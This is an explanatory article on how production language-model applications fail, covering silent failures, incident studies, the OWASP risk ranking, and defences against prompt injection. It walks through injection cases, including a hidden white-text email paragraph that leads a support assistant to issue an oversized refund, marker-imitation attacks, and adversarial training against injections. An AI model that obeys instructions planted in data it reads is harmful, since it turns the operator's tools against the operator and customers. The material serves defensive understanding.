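# Running language model applications in production: how they fail, and how to adapt monitoring, gateways and guardrails

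## How a language model application handles a request

A language model application is a product that builds a prompt, sends it to a language model and uses the answer. Examples include customer-service assistants, coding tools and programs that sort incoming email. The organization that runs the application is its operator. The model often belongs to another company, the model provider, which bills the operator by the token. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes.

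A language model application runs on ordinary servers and can fail in ordinary ways, such as a machine crash or a provider outage. It can also fail while every server reports success, because it accepts free text that can change what it does and returns free text that doesn't have to follow a schema (a fixed description of the permitted fields and values). Operators add software around the model to deal with both kinds of failure. A gateway is a proxy between applications and model providers that routes, limits, retries and logs requests. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that can block, change or reroute an input or output. A monitor collects measurements from the running service and alerts people when the measurements look wrong.

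An imaginary retailer has a support assistant that handles one million requests a day, or about 12 a second on average. The assistant reads the retailer's policy documents and emails from customers, and it can issue refunds.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Before calling the model, the application builds a prompt that combines this message with other text. The prompt starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to answer politely, discuss only the retailer's products, and refund no more than $200 without approval. The earlier turns of the conversation come next, and the application must resend them each time because the model retains nothing between requests. A search step picks the passages of the policy documents that best match the question, and the application adds them to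 the prompt, along with the customer's recent emails and a description of each function the assistant may use. Everything the model reads for one answer is called the context.

The operator's instructions and the customer's email reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, so text in an email can sometimes act as an instruction. The sequence has a maximum length, which is one million tokens for Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Operators on tight budgets tend to use much shorter contexts, and old messages then drop out. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists this loss among fifteen ways such systems fail and notes that it produces no failure signal, because the model never receives the missing text.

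The finished prompt goes to the gateway, which chooses a provider and model, checks that the retailer is within its limits, forwards the request and retries it if the provider has a temporary fault. Gateways are fairly new. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) dates well-known products such as LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter to 2023 and 2024.

The model produces its answer one token at a time. For each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next position. The most common way of drawing is temperature sampling, for which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the formula

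$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the answer so far reads "You can return the kettle within", and only "30", "60" and "90" are serious candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. A lower temperature favors the leading token without ruling out the others, so two customers with the same question can hear of different return periods.

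Many current models also write out their reasoning before the answer. Anthropic bills these thinking tokens as output even when the application never receives the text, and counts them toward the output limit that the operator sets for each request. A limit that suited an older model, which answered straight away, can therefore cut a newer model's answer short.

A long answer takes many seconds, so chat applications usually stream it, showing the text as the model produces it. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* describes the standard mechanism, server-sent events, in which the server sends a series of small messages over one open connection. Streaming complicates output checks, which also happen at this stage, because a guardrail that needs the whole answer must either hold the text back or finish checking after the customer has begun reading.

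Instead of a reply, the model may output the name of a function and its arguments, for instance a refund function with an order number and an amount. The application treats this output, known as a tool call, as a request to run the function. The application's own code runs it, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model, which may then call another tool or write to the customer. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* shows this pattern as a loop that continues as long as the model keeps calling tools. The request about the cracked kettle might take three passes: one to look up the order, one to issue the refund and one to write the reply. An error in the first pass becomes input to the second, where it can lead to an incorrect refund.

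### What conventional web operations relies on

Requests to the retailer's checkout page, by comparison, have fixed fields, such as a product number and a quantity, and the server rejects a quantity that isn't a number, such as "several". The replies also have fixed fields, so an engineer can specify the correct reply to a given order and test for it. When a customer reports a bug, the engineer can usually reproduce it by sending the same input to the same version of the code.

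Every web response also carries a three-digit HTTP status code that shows whether the request failed. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a problem on the server. Monitoring software counts these codes and alerts an engineer when failures increase.

The standard short list of things to watch comes from Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering* by Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016). It names four "golden signals":

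- Latency is the time it takes to service a request. Google recommends tracking failed requests separately, because a fast failure makes the average look better than it is.
- Traffic is the demand on the system, for a web service usually the number of HTTP requests per second.
- Errors are the rate of requests that fail.
- Saturation is how full the service is, measured on whichever resource is scarcest, such as memory.

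All four remain useful for the support assistant, with some adjustment. Latency becomes two measurements, the wait for the first word and the wait for the last. Traffic in requests per second is a poor measure of load when one request holds 500 tokens and the next holds 100,000, so operators also count tokens. The provider's status codes distinguish types of error. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 429 for a customer over its rate limit, 500 for an internal error, 504 for a timeout and 529 for an overloaded service.

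Google defined errors more broadly than many dashboards do. Its definition covers explicit failures such as a 500, responses slower than the operator has promised, and a 200 that carries the wrong content. A load balancer, the machine that spreads requests across servers, can count the 500s, but Google warned that only end-to-end tests can detect wrong content. So this last kind of error is older than language models. Tests for it are easy to write for the checkout page, though, because someone knows what the right response looks like.

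### Which assumptions fail

For the assistant, nobody can write down all the right payloads. Take an answer of 500 tokens and, for illustration, a vocabulary of 200,000. The number of possible answers is

$$200{,}000^{500} = 2^{500} \times 10^{2500} \approx 10^{2650}$$

Nearly all of these are gibberish that no model would produce, so the figure overstates the practical problem. A better measure is the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) estimates it for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models by sampling many answers, averaging the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) over the steps of each answer, and taking the exponential. A branching factor of 1 would mean that only one token was possible at each step. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same work, reports that alignment tuning,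 the training that turns a raw text predictor into a well-behaved assistant, sharply concentrates the probabilities from the first tokens of an answer onward.

Even after that narrowing, there are too many possible answers to review. If the assistant has a branching factor of only 1.2, a length of 500 tokens still allows $1.2^{500}$, or about $4 \times 10^{39}$, effectively different answers. At a million a day, the retailer would need around $10^{31}$ years to see them all. It therefore cannot approve the answers in advance, but it can test a sample and write rules about particular properties of an answer, such as whether it promises a refund.

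Operators can force some outputs into a schema, and they should do so for tool calls. In a refund call, for example, the schema guarantees that the amount is a number, but not that the customer is owed that amount, because that depends on the order and the refund policy, which the schema does not contain.

Bugs also become hard to reproduce, partly because of random sampling. Operators used to be able to suppress it by setting the temperature to zero, but that option is disappearing. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in the API version of October 21, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not offer it either. Even at zero, identical requests could give different answers. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly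 changes the arithmetic for each request. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, which changes the rest of the answer. Willison (2025) quotes the AI lab Thinking Machines, which identified varying server load as the primary reason that nearly all model services give unrepeatable answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* illustrates the effect with the one-letter prompt "x", for which the probabilities returned by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept fluctuating over two weeks.

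Overall success rates can vary much less between runs than individual answers do. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, researchers ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. An engineer at the retailer who replays the request behind one customer's complaint may well see a good answer. Replaying a thousand similar requests gives the engineer a failure rate to act on.

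The operator also doesn't control the software's version. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and retired it from its own API on November 30. If the retailer was using the model through that API, nobody can now rerun the request behind a September complaint on the same model.

Status codes give information about the delivery of an answer but very little about the answer itself. Anthropic includes a field in each successful response giving the reason the model stopped: it may have finished normally, hit the length cap in mid-sentence, called a tool, or declined to respond. Even a refusal by the provider's safety classifiers returns a 200. An application that ignores this field will show the customer half an answer or an empty box and count it as a success. The status code is even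 less informative with streaming, because the server sends the 200 before the answer is complete, and Anthropic warns that an error can still occur after that. Careful software can detect these cases from the response, but a fluent, complete and false statement about the returns policy has the same status code and stop reason as a true one.

### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure shows up in error codes, crashes, timeouts or latency. In a silent failure, the service reports success but the content is wrong, harmful or corrupted. Pandey and Singh use the same terms to classify gateway failures.

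A loud failure is obvious when it happens. Suppose the provider is overloaded and answers the assistant's requests with error code 529. Customers see an apology, the error rate jumps, and an engineer gets an alert within minutes and switches to another provider.

A failure can also occur without raising an error. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle sends two messages in quick succession: "It arrived broken" and "I bought it six weeks ago". Two processes pick them up at the same moment. Each reads the stored conversation, adds its own message, calls the model and writes the conversation back. The second write erases the first, which contained the damage report. On the next turn, the model receives only the message about the purchase date, so the assistant refuses a refund because the 30-day return period is over. Every request returned a 200 status, and the model made no mistake with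 the text it had.

Pandey and Singh found this fault while stress-testing a gateway. Latency, error rate and server health all looked normal. They noticed the fault only because they were also scoring whether the model stayed in character over long conversations, and the scores dropped when traffic was heavy. Their catalogue of five failures, two of them silent, is too small to settle their claim that silent failures are the most severe kind. They argue more convincingly that silent failures last longer because nothing alerts an engineer to them. If one answer in a thousand from the retailer's assistant were silently wrong, a thousand customers a day would get a wrong answer while the error graph stayed at zero.

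Silent failures can start at any point on the request path. *Ekka* (2026) studies bugs in the software that runs models that degrade the output while the server keeps processing requests without reporting an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies tool replies that are well formed and have a 200 status but do not answer the request. The retailer's order lookup would fail this way if it ignored a misspelled filter and returned another customer's order. In that paper's tests, agents without protection gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time.

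A loud failure can also turn into a silent one inside the application. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant system in which a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page to a store of news items. A model later treated the page as news and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system sent the analysis to its user in a routine digest, and all its automated tests passed. Wu's evidence comes from a single system with a single operator, but the same failure could occur in ordinary applications. If the retailer's order database returned an error page and the application pasted it into the context, the model could similarly tell the customer that the parcel was delayed at a depot.

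## What incident records show

Much of the evidence on production failures comes from incident records, the tickets a company opens when something goes wrong. A failure gets a ticket only after a person or a monitor notices it, so these records cover obvious failures better than silent ones. Two studies of Microsoft's records give detailed figures, mostly about the provider's servers that run the models rather than the applications operators build on them.

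### Incidents at Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Its general statistics, such as who noticed the problem, come from hundreds of thousands of tickets for these services and an equal number for Microsoft's other cloud services. Its findings on symptoms and causes come from a much smaller set of severe incidents that had a detailed explanation on file, excluding false alarms. Two researchers classified these incidents by hand and agreed on nearly all of them.

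Degraded performance, such as slow or unavailable services, was the main symptom in 49.8% of the severe incidents. Another 35.7% were deployment failures, in which a model, the computing resources it needed or a customer's fine-tuning job did not start properly. The remaining 14.5% were silent failures, which the study calls "invalid inference". Most of these involved poor answers, sometimes to simple prompts. In the rest, a content filter let harmful text through or blocked acceptable text.

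The causes could be mundane. Faulty GPUs, the chips that run the models, processed requests incorrectly and produced gibberish. In another case, a model failed to deploy correctly, but the code discarded the error and the invalid model kept serving requests. If the retailer's provider had either fault, the support assistant could receive nonsense with a 200 status.

Microsoft's monitors missed more problems in the generative AI services than in its other services, and engineers took longer to deal with them:

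| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported before a monitor did | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean time to mitigate, in normalized units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Monitors may struggle with these services because the services are new. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. New services of any kind are likely to have patchy monitoring. Chen and colleagues report that users were often the ones to notice invalid inference, which could also reflect monitors failing to distinguish bad answers from good ones. The comparison does not adjust for the age of the services, so it can't separate these explanations.

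The difficulty of judging text probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if invalid inference made up 14.5% of all incidents, as it did of the severe ones, and people reported every case, they would still have reported 28% of the other incidents, twice the rate for Microsoft's other services. The youth of the services is a good candidate for explaining the rest of the gap.

The false alarms depend on where the threshold is set. One monitor in the study opens a severe incident when more than 4% of calls fail over an hour. A lower threshold would catch smaller problems but raise more false alarms. For the retailer's assistant, 4% of an hour's traffic is about 1,700 requests. If one answer in a thousand were wrong, that would be about 42 wrong answers an hour, far below the threshold even if the monitor could count them.

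The longer repair times held for every type of fix. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of diagnosis, since a strange output can come from broken hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse. Tickets filed by people also took longer to resolve than monitor-generated tickets, which often include diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide.

These data are almost three years old. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers more recent data from all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft model-serving platform from April to June 2025. About 60% arose in the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and most of those were timeouts or exhausted resources. Automatic alerts detected 115 incidents, or 74%, before a customer reported them. Nearly half of all incidents needed no action beyond monitoring.

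Every incident in the study has an error code, so none is a case in which requests simply returned 200 with bad content. The code was HTTP 500 for 115 incidents and one of five others for the remaining 41. There were also 115 automatic detections, but these were not necessarily the same incidents as those with HTTP 500.

The study includes bad output only where it caused an error. Misconfigured models produced invalid output in about five incidents. In one case study, speech models under heavy load sometimes produced malformed sequences, which crashed the software that tried to read them and caused 500-level errors.

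### How severity and alerts filter the record

The 156-incident study includes only failures that were noticed and that Microsoft rated as severe. An outage easily meets both conditions because it stops every request and sets off an alert. A fault that spoils one answer in a thousand is less likely to meet them, because the service still looks available and each complaint seems to be about a single odd reply. Ranganathan and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out less severe incidents may bias the results.

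A short calculation shows how large the bias could be. Let $r$ be the share of recorded incidents that are silent, and let $k$ be the chance that a silent failure enters the record divided by the chance that a loud one does. The true share of silent failures is then

$$s = \frac{r/k}{r/k + (1-r)}$$

Chen and colleagues' figure for $r$ is 0.145. If silent failures are half as likely as loud ones to be recorded, their true share is 25%. The share rises to 40% if they are a quarter as likely to be recorded, and to 63% if they are a tenth as likely. Neither study estimates $k$, so 14.5% is best treated as a minimum.

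Even a complete provider record would omit failures in the operator's own code. When two processes overwrote each other and the assistant lost the customer's report of a cracked kettle, Microsoft, the provider, would have had nothing to record because it had answered both requests correctly.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Detailed postmortems, such as those Anthropic has published about losses of answer quality, can describe failures that these counts miss. Wu applied the method to a whole system, the personal assistant that had reported an imaginary crisis at Hugging Face. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs and uses eight model providers. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures, which fall into five groups:

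- Eight involved a missed operational step or a misleading diagnostic tool. In one, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because macOS denied the backup job access. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty results as normal.
- In five, software lost or garbled the error on its way to a person. When a provider's quota ran out, three layers of software each removed some detail, until the alert said only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".
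- Four came from a wrong assumption in the code. One program identified each line of a model's output by its position, so when the model left out a line, users received messages with the wrong text in the title.
- In four, the system turned stray or missing information into a false report. One job received a list of recent research papers and announced a software release that had never happened.
- One came from a difference between the development machine and the production machine.

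Wu considers the false reports the most dangerous group, but they make up only four of the 22. Most of the others could have happened in an automated system without a language model, though the model sometimes contributed indirectly. In one incident, it saved its notes under a filename reserved for control instructions. This put the assistant into a mode where it answered every message with a standard acknowledgment. Other software removed these acknowledgments, so the user received no replies for 13 hours.

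That was the shortest silence in the study, and the 60-day backup failure was the longest. By comparison, engineers on Microsoft's platform mitigated three-quarters of the April 2025 incidents within about 32 hours of onset, according to Ranganathan and colleagues. If one in a thousand of the retailer's answers were wrong, it would give about 540 wrong answers during 13 hours of silence and about 60,000 during 60 days.

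The system had 4,286 unit tests (automated checks of small pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its configuration and behavior. Nearly all of them kept passing during most of the incidents. For months, 67 of the checks had run empty code and passed each time. A person reading the system's output discovered roughly 70% of the failures. The tests discovered almost none, partly by definition, because a fault that a test caught in time never became a silent incident.

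Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would largely block a repeat of 13 of the 15, so they protect mainly against failures that have already happened.

Records from a single system can show that a failure is possible, how it unfolds and how long it can last, but not how common it is elsewhere. Wu and Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also helped build the system and write the paper. The records leave out failures that were still silent in June, so some failures may have stayed silent for more than 60 days.

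The 70% figure is especially hard to apply to other systems. Wu's system writes to one attentive user, who can read most of what it produces. If a member of the retailer's staff read 200 randomly chosen answers a day, they would have only an 18% chance on any given day of seeing a fault that affects one answer in a thousand.

### OWASP's ranking of security risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of the main security risks in software. In August 2026, it released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment, but this one also used incident data, which cover operators' applications and the software around them as well as the models.

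According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for the project's classifiers, which are programs that sort records into categories. The final ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a practitioner vote and one quarter to the incidents, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override the vote.

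Suppose each source gives a risk a score from 0 to 10. A risk with 10 from the voters and 1 from the incident data would get 7.75 overall, while one with 3 from the voters and 10 from the incident data would get only 4.75. The incident data can move a risk up or down the ranking, but they can't put a risk that voters scored low at the top.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from another security company, lists the results:

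| 2026 rank | Risk | Meaning | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text in the context makes the model do something the operator did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential or personal data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset, tool or software component from elsewhere is compromised | 3 |
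| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training or stored data to change the model's behavior | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts the service or runs up its costs | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model produces false but credible output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users obtain the system prompt or other text meant to stay hidden | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search index that supplies documents leak or alter data | 8 |
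| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

The rankings by vote and by incidents differed most on two entries. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, a difference Invicti calls the widest in the list.

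### Why prompt injection has a low count

OWASP attributes the low count to defensive work: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). On this view, the count understates the danger because operators are spending money to hold it off.

This is plausible, but the count alone can't confirm it. The number would also be low if attacks were rare or if victims did not disclose them. Security teams work hard against supply-chain flaws too, and vulnerability databases still list many of those. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, any successful defense must come mostly from limits outside the model, such as restricted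 permissions.

Under-reporting would lower the count whether or not the defenses worked. Vulnerability databases mainly serve people who install software and need to know which versions need fixing. The retailer's assistant is a private application that nobody else installs. If an email tricked it into issuing a refund, the retailer could change the prompt and absorb the loss without telling anyone.

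Classification also matters, because one attack can fit several categories. An email that makes an assistant reveal another customer's address is prompt injection if classified by cause, and sensitive information disclosure if classified by effect.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, show how much incident counts can depend on the labels used. They collected 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language model components and were published between January 2025 and January 2026. After excluding those about unrelated software, they drew 100 at random, and two researchers labeled them by hand with OWASP's 2025 categories. Supply chain applied to 44 advisories, excessive agency to 20 and prompt injection to 18, and 37 fell into more than one category.

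Prompt injection ranked third in a collection of the same general kind as OWASP's. The sample is small, but if random error were the only problem, the true share would be between about 12% and 27%, which is hard to reconcile with a rank outside the top ten. The two collections differ in their sources and categories, so the comparison does not prove that OWASP miscounted.

Prompt injections could be missing from a count because GitHub's advisories carry a standard label for the coding error, such as code injection, but have no field to show that a language model was involved. For example, an advisory for spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-processing software, is correctly labeled code injection, but the attack works through prompt templates and text that the model generates. A classifier that relied on the label would miss the prompt's part in the attack.

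The high count for misinformation also depends on classification. A false answer needs no software flaw, so most of these records presumably came from the database of AI harms, and misinformation's rank depends on how many records the project took from each source. Such records are also hard to add together. One public collection, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, counts real breaches, published vulnerabilities, research demonstrations and findings from security tests all as incidents, so a flaw that nobody has exploited can count as much as an attack that harmed people.

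On misinformation, OWASP explains that model output now drives tool calls and decisions, so a wrong answer more often leads to a wrong action. That fits the retailer's assistant, which can issue a refund based on its own mistake. But the record doesn't show how many answers the applications gave or how many injections attackers tried, so the retailer can't turn either incident count into a probability for its own million requests a day.

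## Inputs that change what the service does

Every token in the context can change the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Operators depend on this when they write a system prompt, as do customers when they ask a question. But a sentence in an email, a policy document or a reply from another company's server can change what the retailer's assistant does in the same way, even if whoever wrote it has no authority over the assistant.

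In the earlier return period example, the assistant says 30 days 67% of the time and 60 days 24% of the time at a temperature of 1. If a customer's email mentions a 60-day return period and this raises the logit of "60" by 1.5, the assistant says 60 days 59% of the time and 30 days 36%. The calculation does not record who mentioned 60 days or whether they were right.

### Why a prompt can't keep data out of the command

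Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers found a complete fix. Suppose the retailer's website looks up orders by email address. If its code pastes whatever the customer typed into a database command, the customer can type a quotation mark that ends the address early and then add a command of their own. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The fix is a parameterized query, in which the website sends a command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`, and supplies the address separately. Because the database interprets the command without the address, it treats whatever the customer typed as an address.

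A prompt has no such placeholder. Chat formats put special markers between the system prompt, the user's message and the tool results, and the serving software can stop customers from typing the real markers. But the markers are tokens in the sequence, and the model treats the text around them differently only because it learned to. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several attacks, including one that imitates the markers.

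*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sets out what follows from this. It starts with the confused deputy, a known type of flaw that lets an outsider trick a program with special privileges into using them on the outsider's behalf. If the retailer's order server let one customer read another's orders, a programmer could fix it by adding a check on who owns each order.

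David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because prompt injection has no fix equivalent to parameterized queries, which prevent SQL injection. The model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark which text is data, or train the model to ignore instructions inside data, but these methods add a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying technology doesn't have. On this view, there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly.

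This argument is better evidence that resistance can't be guaranteed than it is of how often models will fail. People have no built-in barrier between information and orders either, yet they ignore most orders from strangers, and training could make a model about as reliable. But an attacker can keep trying new wordings, so a low average failure rate is only limited reassurance. The argument also applies only to current designs, and a future model might enforce a real separation. That had not happened by June 2026, when the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel described prompt injection as an unsolved architectural problem (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

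If David C is right, operators must plan for some attacks to succeed. The post advises them to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. It recommends using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do, and logging inputs, outputs and tool calls. Failed tool calls deserve attention because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. Blocking known phrases helps little, since attackers can reword them endlessly.

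The retailer's remaining risk depends partly on how often injections work and how much each success costs. If 500 emails a day carried an injection, 1% of them worked and each success cost $180, the retailer would lose $900 a day. Better training might reduce the 1%, but the retailer can't know what rate the next attacker will achieve, and it has more control over the cost of each success.

### Four ways for text to steer the assistant

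In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. A customer might wrap a forbidden request in a story or a game to get the assistant to answer it. Because the request itself is the problem, the model can stop the attack by refusing. Claims of successful jailbreaks need checking. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had come from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

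An indirect injection arrives inside material that the model needs for a legitimate task. He et al. point out that refusing is therefore a poor defense. If the assistant stops work whenever an email looks suspicious, it blocks the attack, but the customer with a broken kettle gets no refund. The assistant has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the rest of the email. Attackers can target data as well as money. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract company information by sending an email.

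He and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy and the outside data is not. The retailer can't assume its users are trustworthy, because anyone can be a customer, and the customer who is chatting may also have written the email. It should treat both the chat and the email as untrusted.

Injected text can also persist. If the assistant saves notes about customers or searches past support tickets, an instruction that enters once can return in many later contexts. If the search step retrieved a bad ticket for one request in 200, that ticket would reach 5,000 requests a day. Deleting the ticket would not remove summaries or notes the model had already written from it. Text can persist this way without an attacker, as it did when the model in Wu's system saved its notes under a reserved filename.

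Users often steer a model without meaning any harm. A customer who writes "I assume I have 60 days?" may get a different answer from one who asks how long the return period is. A question in Spanish may match different passages of an English policy document. Instructions that work in a short conversation may also work less well in a long one. A 1,000-token system prompt makes up half of a 2,000-token context but only 1% of a 100,000-token one, although its influence doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion. None of these requests contains an injection for a classifier to flag, so the retailer should vary the wording, language and length of the requests in its tests.

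### One email through the assistant

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle sends an email whose second paragraph is white text on a white background. That paragraph imitates a note from the retailer's returns department and mentions a refund much larger than the price of the kettle.

1. The application converts the email to plain text. This removes the colors, so the hidden paragraph now looks like the rest of the message.
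2. The application adds the converted email to the context.
3. On the first pass, the model looks up the order. The result shows that the kettle cost $40.
4. On the second pass, the model outputs a refund call for $180. The schema requires a number, and 180 is a number. The amount is also under $200, so nobody has to approve it.
5. The application issues the refund, and on the third pass the model writes a polite confirmation.

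Every request returns a 200 status, which makes this a silent failure. An engineer can later find the cause only if the retailer kept the full text the model read.

Converting web pages to plain text can make injected instructions more likely to work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 13 models by having them summarize 100 web pages with real injections, each supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text, compared with 1.1% with the page's HTML. The HTML often shows that a passage is invisible, and plain text loses that clue. The rate fell to 0.2% when the input also included the server's technical headers, but part of that drop came from inputs that were too long for some models to process.

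Small models were the most vulnerable, at 8% on plain text. The other groups, including closed models such as OpenAI's, were between 2.4% and 3.4%. In six trials a model recognized the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in the output does not show that the model resisted. The retailer could easily remove invisible text before converting an email, but this would not stop an injection in visible text.

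The summarization task gave the models no tools, and most of the injections were crude. The rates therefore can't predict how often an email designed to get a refund would succeed.

### Training models to rank their instructions

Model providers try to reduce these rates by training models to give some sources priority over others. The system prompt usually ranks above the user's message, and both rank above retrieved documents and tool results. Because the model learns this ranking from examples, it has a strong tendency to follow it, but no software enforces it.

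One method starts with a task that contains no attack. The trainers record what the model does, insert an injection into the data and train the model to act as it did before. He and colleagues express this as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the model's action at step $t$ of the clean task, $H'_t$ is the context with the injection added, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that action. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to act as if the injection were absent. A second method, reinforcement learning, lets the model choose its own actions. It receives a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise.

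Both methods need a supply of attacks, and providers increasingly use models to write them. *PISmith* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models, so the attacker had to find new attacks as the defenders improved. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and reported several times fewer failures than the previous model on its hardest benchmark of direct injections. Direct injections come from the user, so this result doesn't establish how well the model resists attacks hidden in emails.

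He and colleagues found that training a model on attacks from a more successful attacker does not necessarily produce a better defense. They ran two published attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks and tested both copies on 40 different tasks, using three attacks that neither copy had seen. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with both training methods.

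| Model and training method | Hijacked after RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after PISmith's attacks | Clean tasks completed after RL-Hammer's attacks | Clean tasks completed after PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, copying clean actions | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
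| Llama, copying clean actions | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

The hijacking figures are for whichever of the three attacks worked best. In three of the four settings, the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The proposed reason is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it with different wording. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so a model trained on thousands of attacks may learn to resist only a few tricks.

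The gap is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. On Qwen with reinforcement learning, the gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If the two collections were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The other three settings differ by only one or two tasks. The results are weak evidence that more attacks make a model less safe, though they are good evidence that more attacks do not guarantee a safer one.

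Neither collection left Qwen more vulnerable than it was before training. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them with an untrained Qwen. "Easier to hijack" therefore means easier than the copy trained on the smaller collection.

Training also made the models less useful. Before training, Qwen completed 61.9% of clean tasks and Llama 40.2%. Training them to copy clean actions gave some of the lowest hijacking rates but reduced Llama's completion rate to about 16%. A model can be hard to hijack because it gives up on most tasks, which makes it little help to customers.

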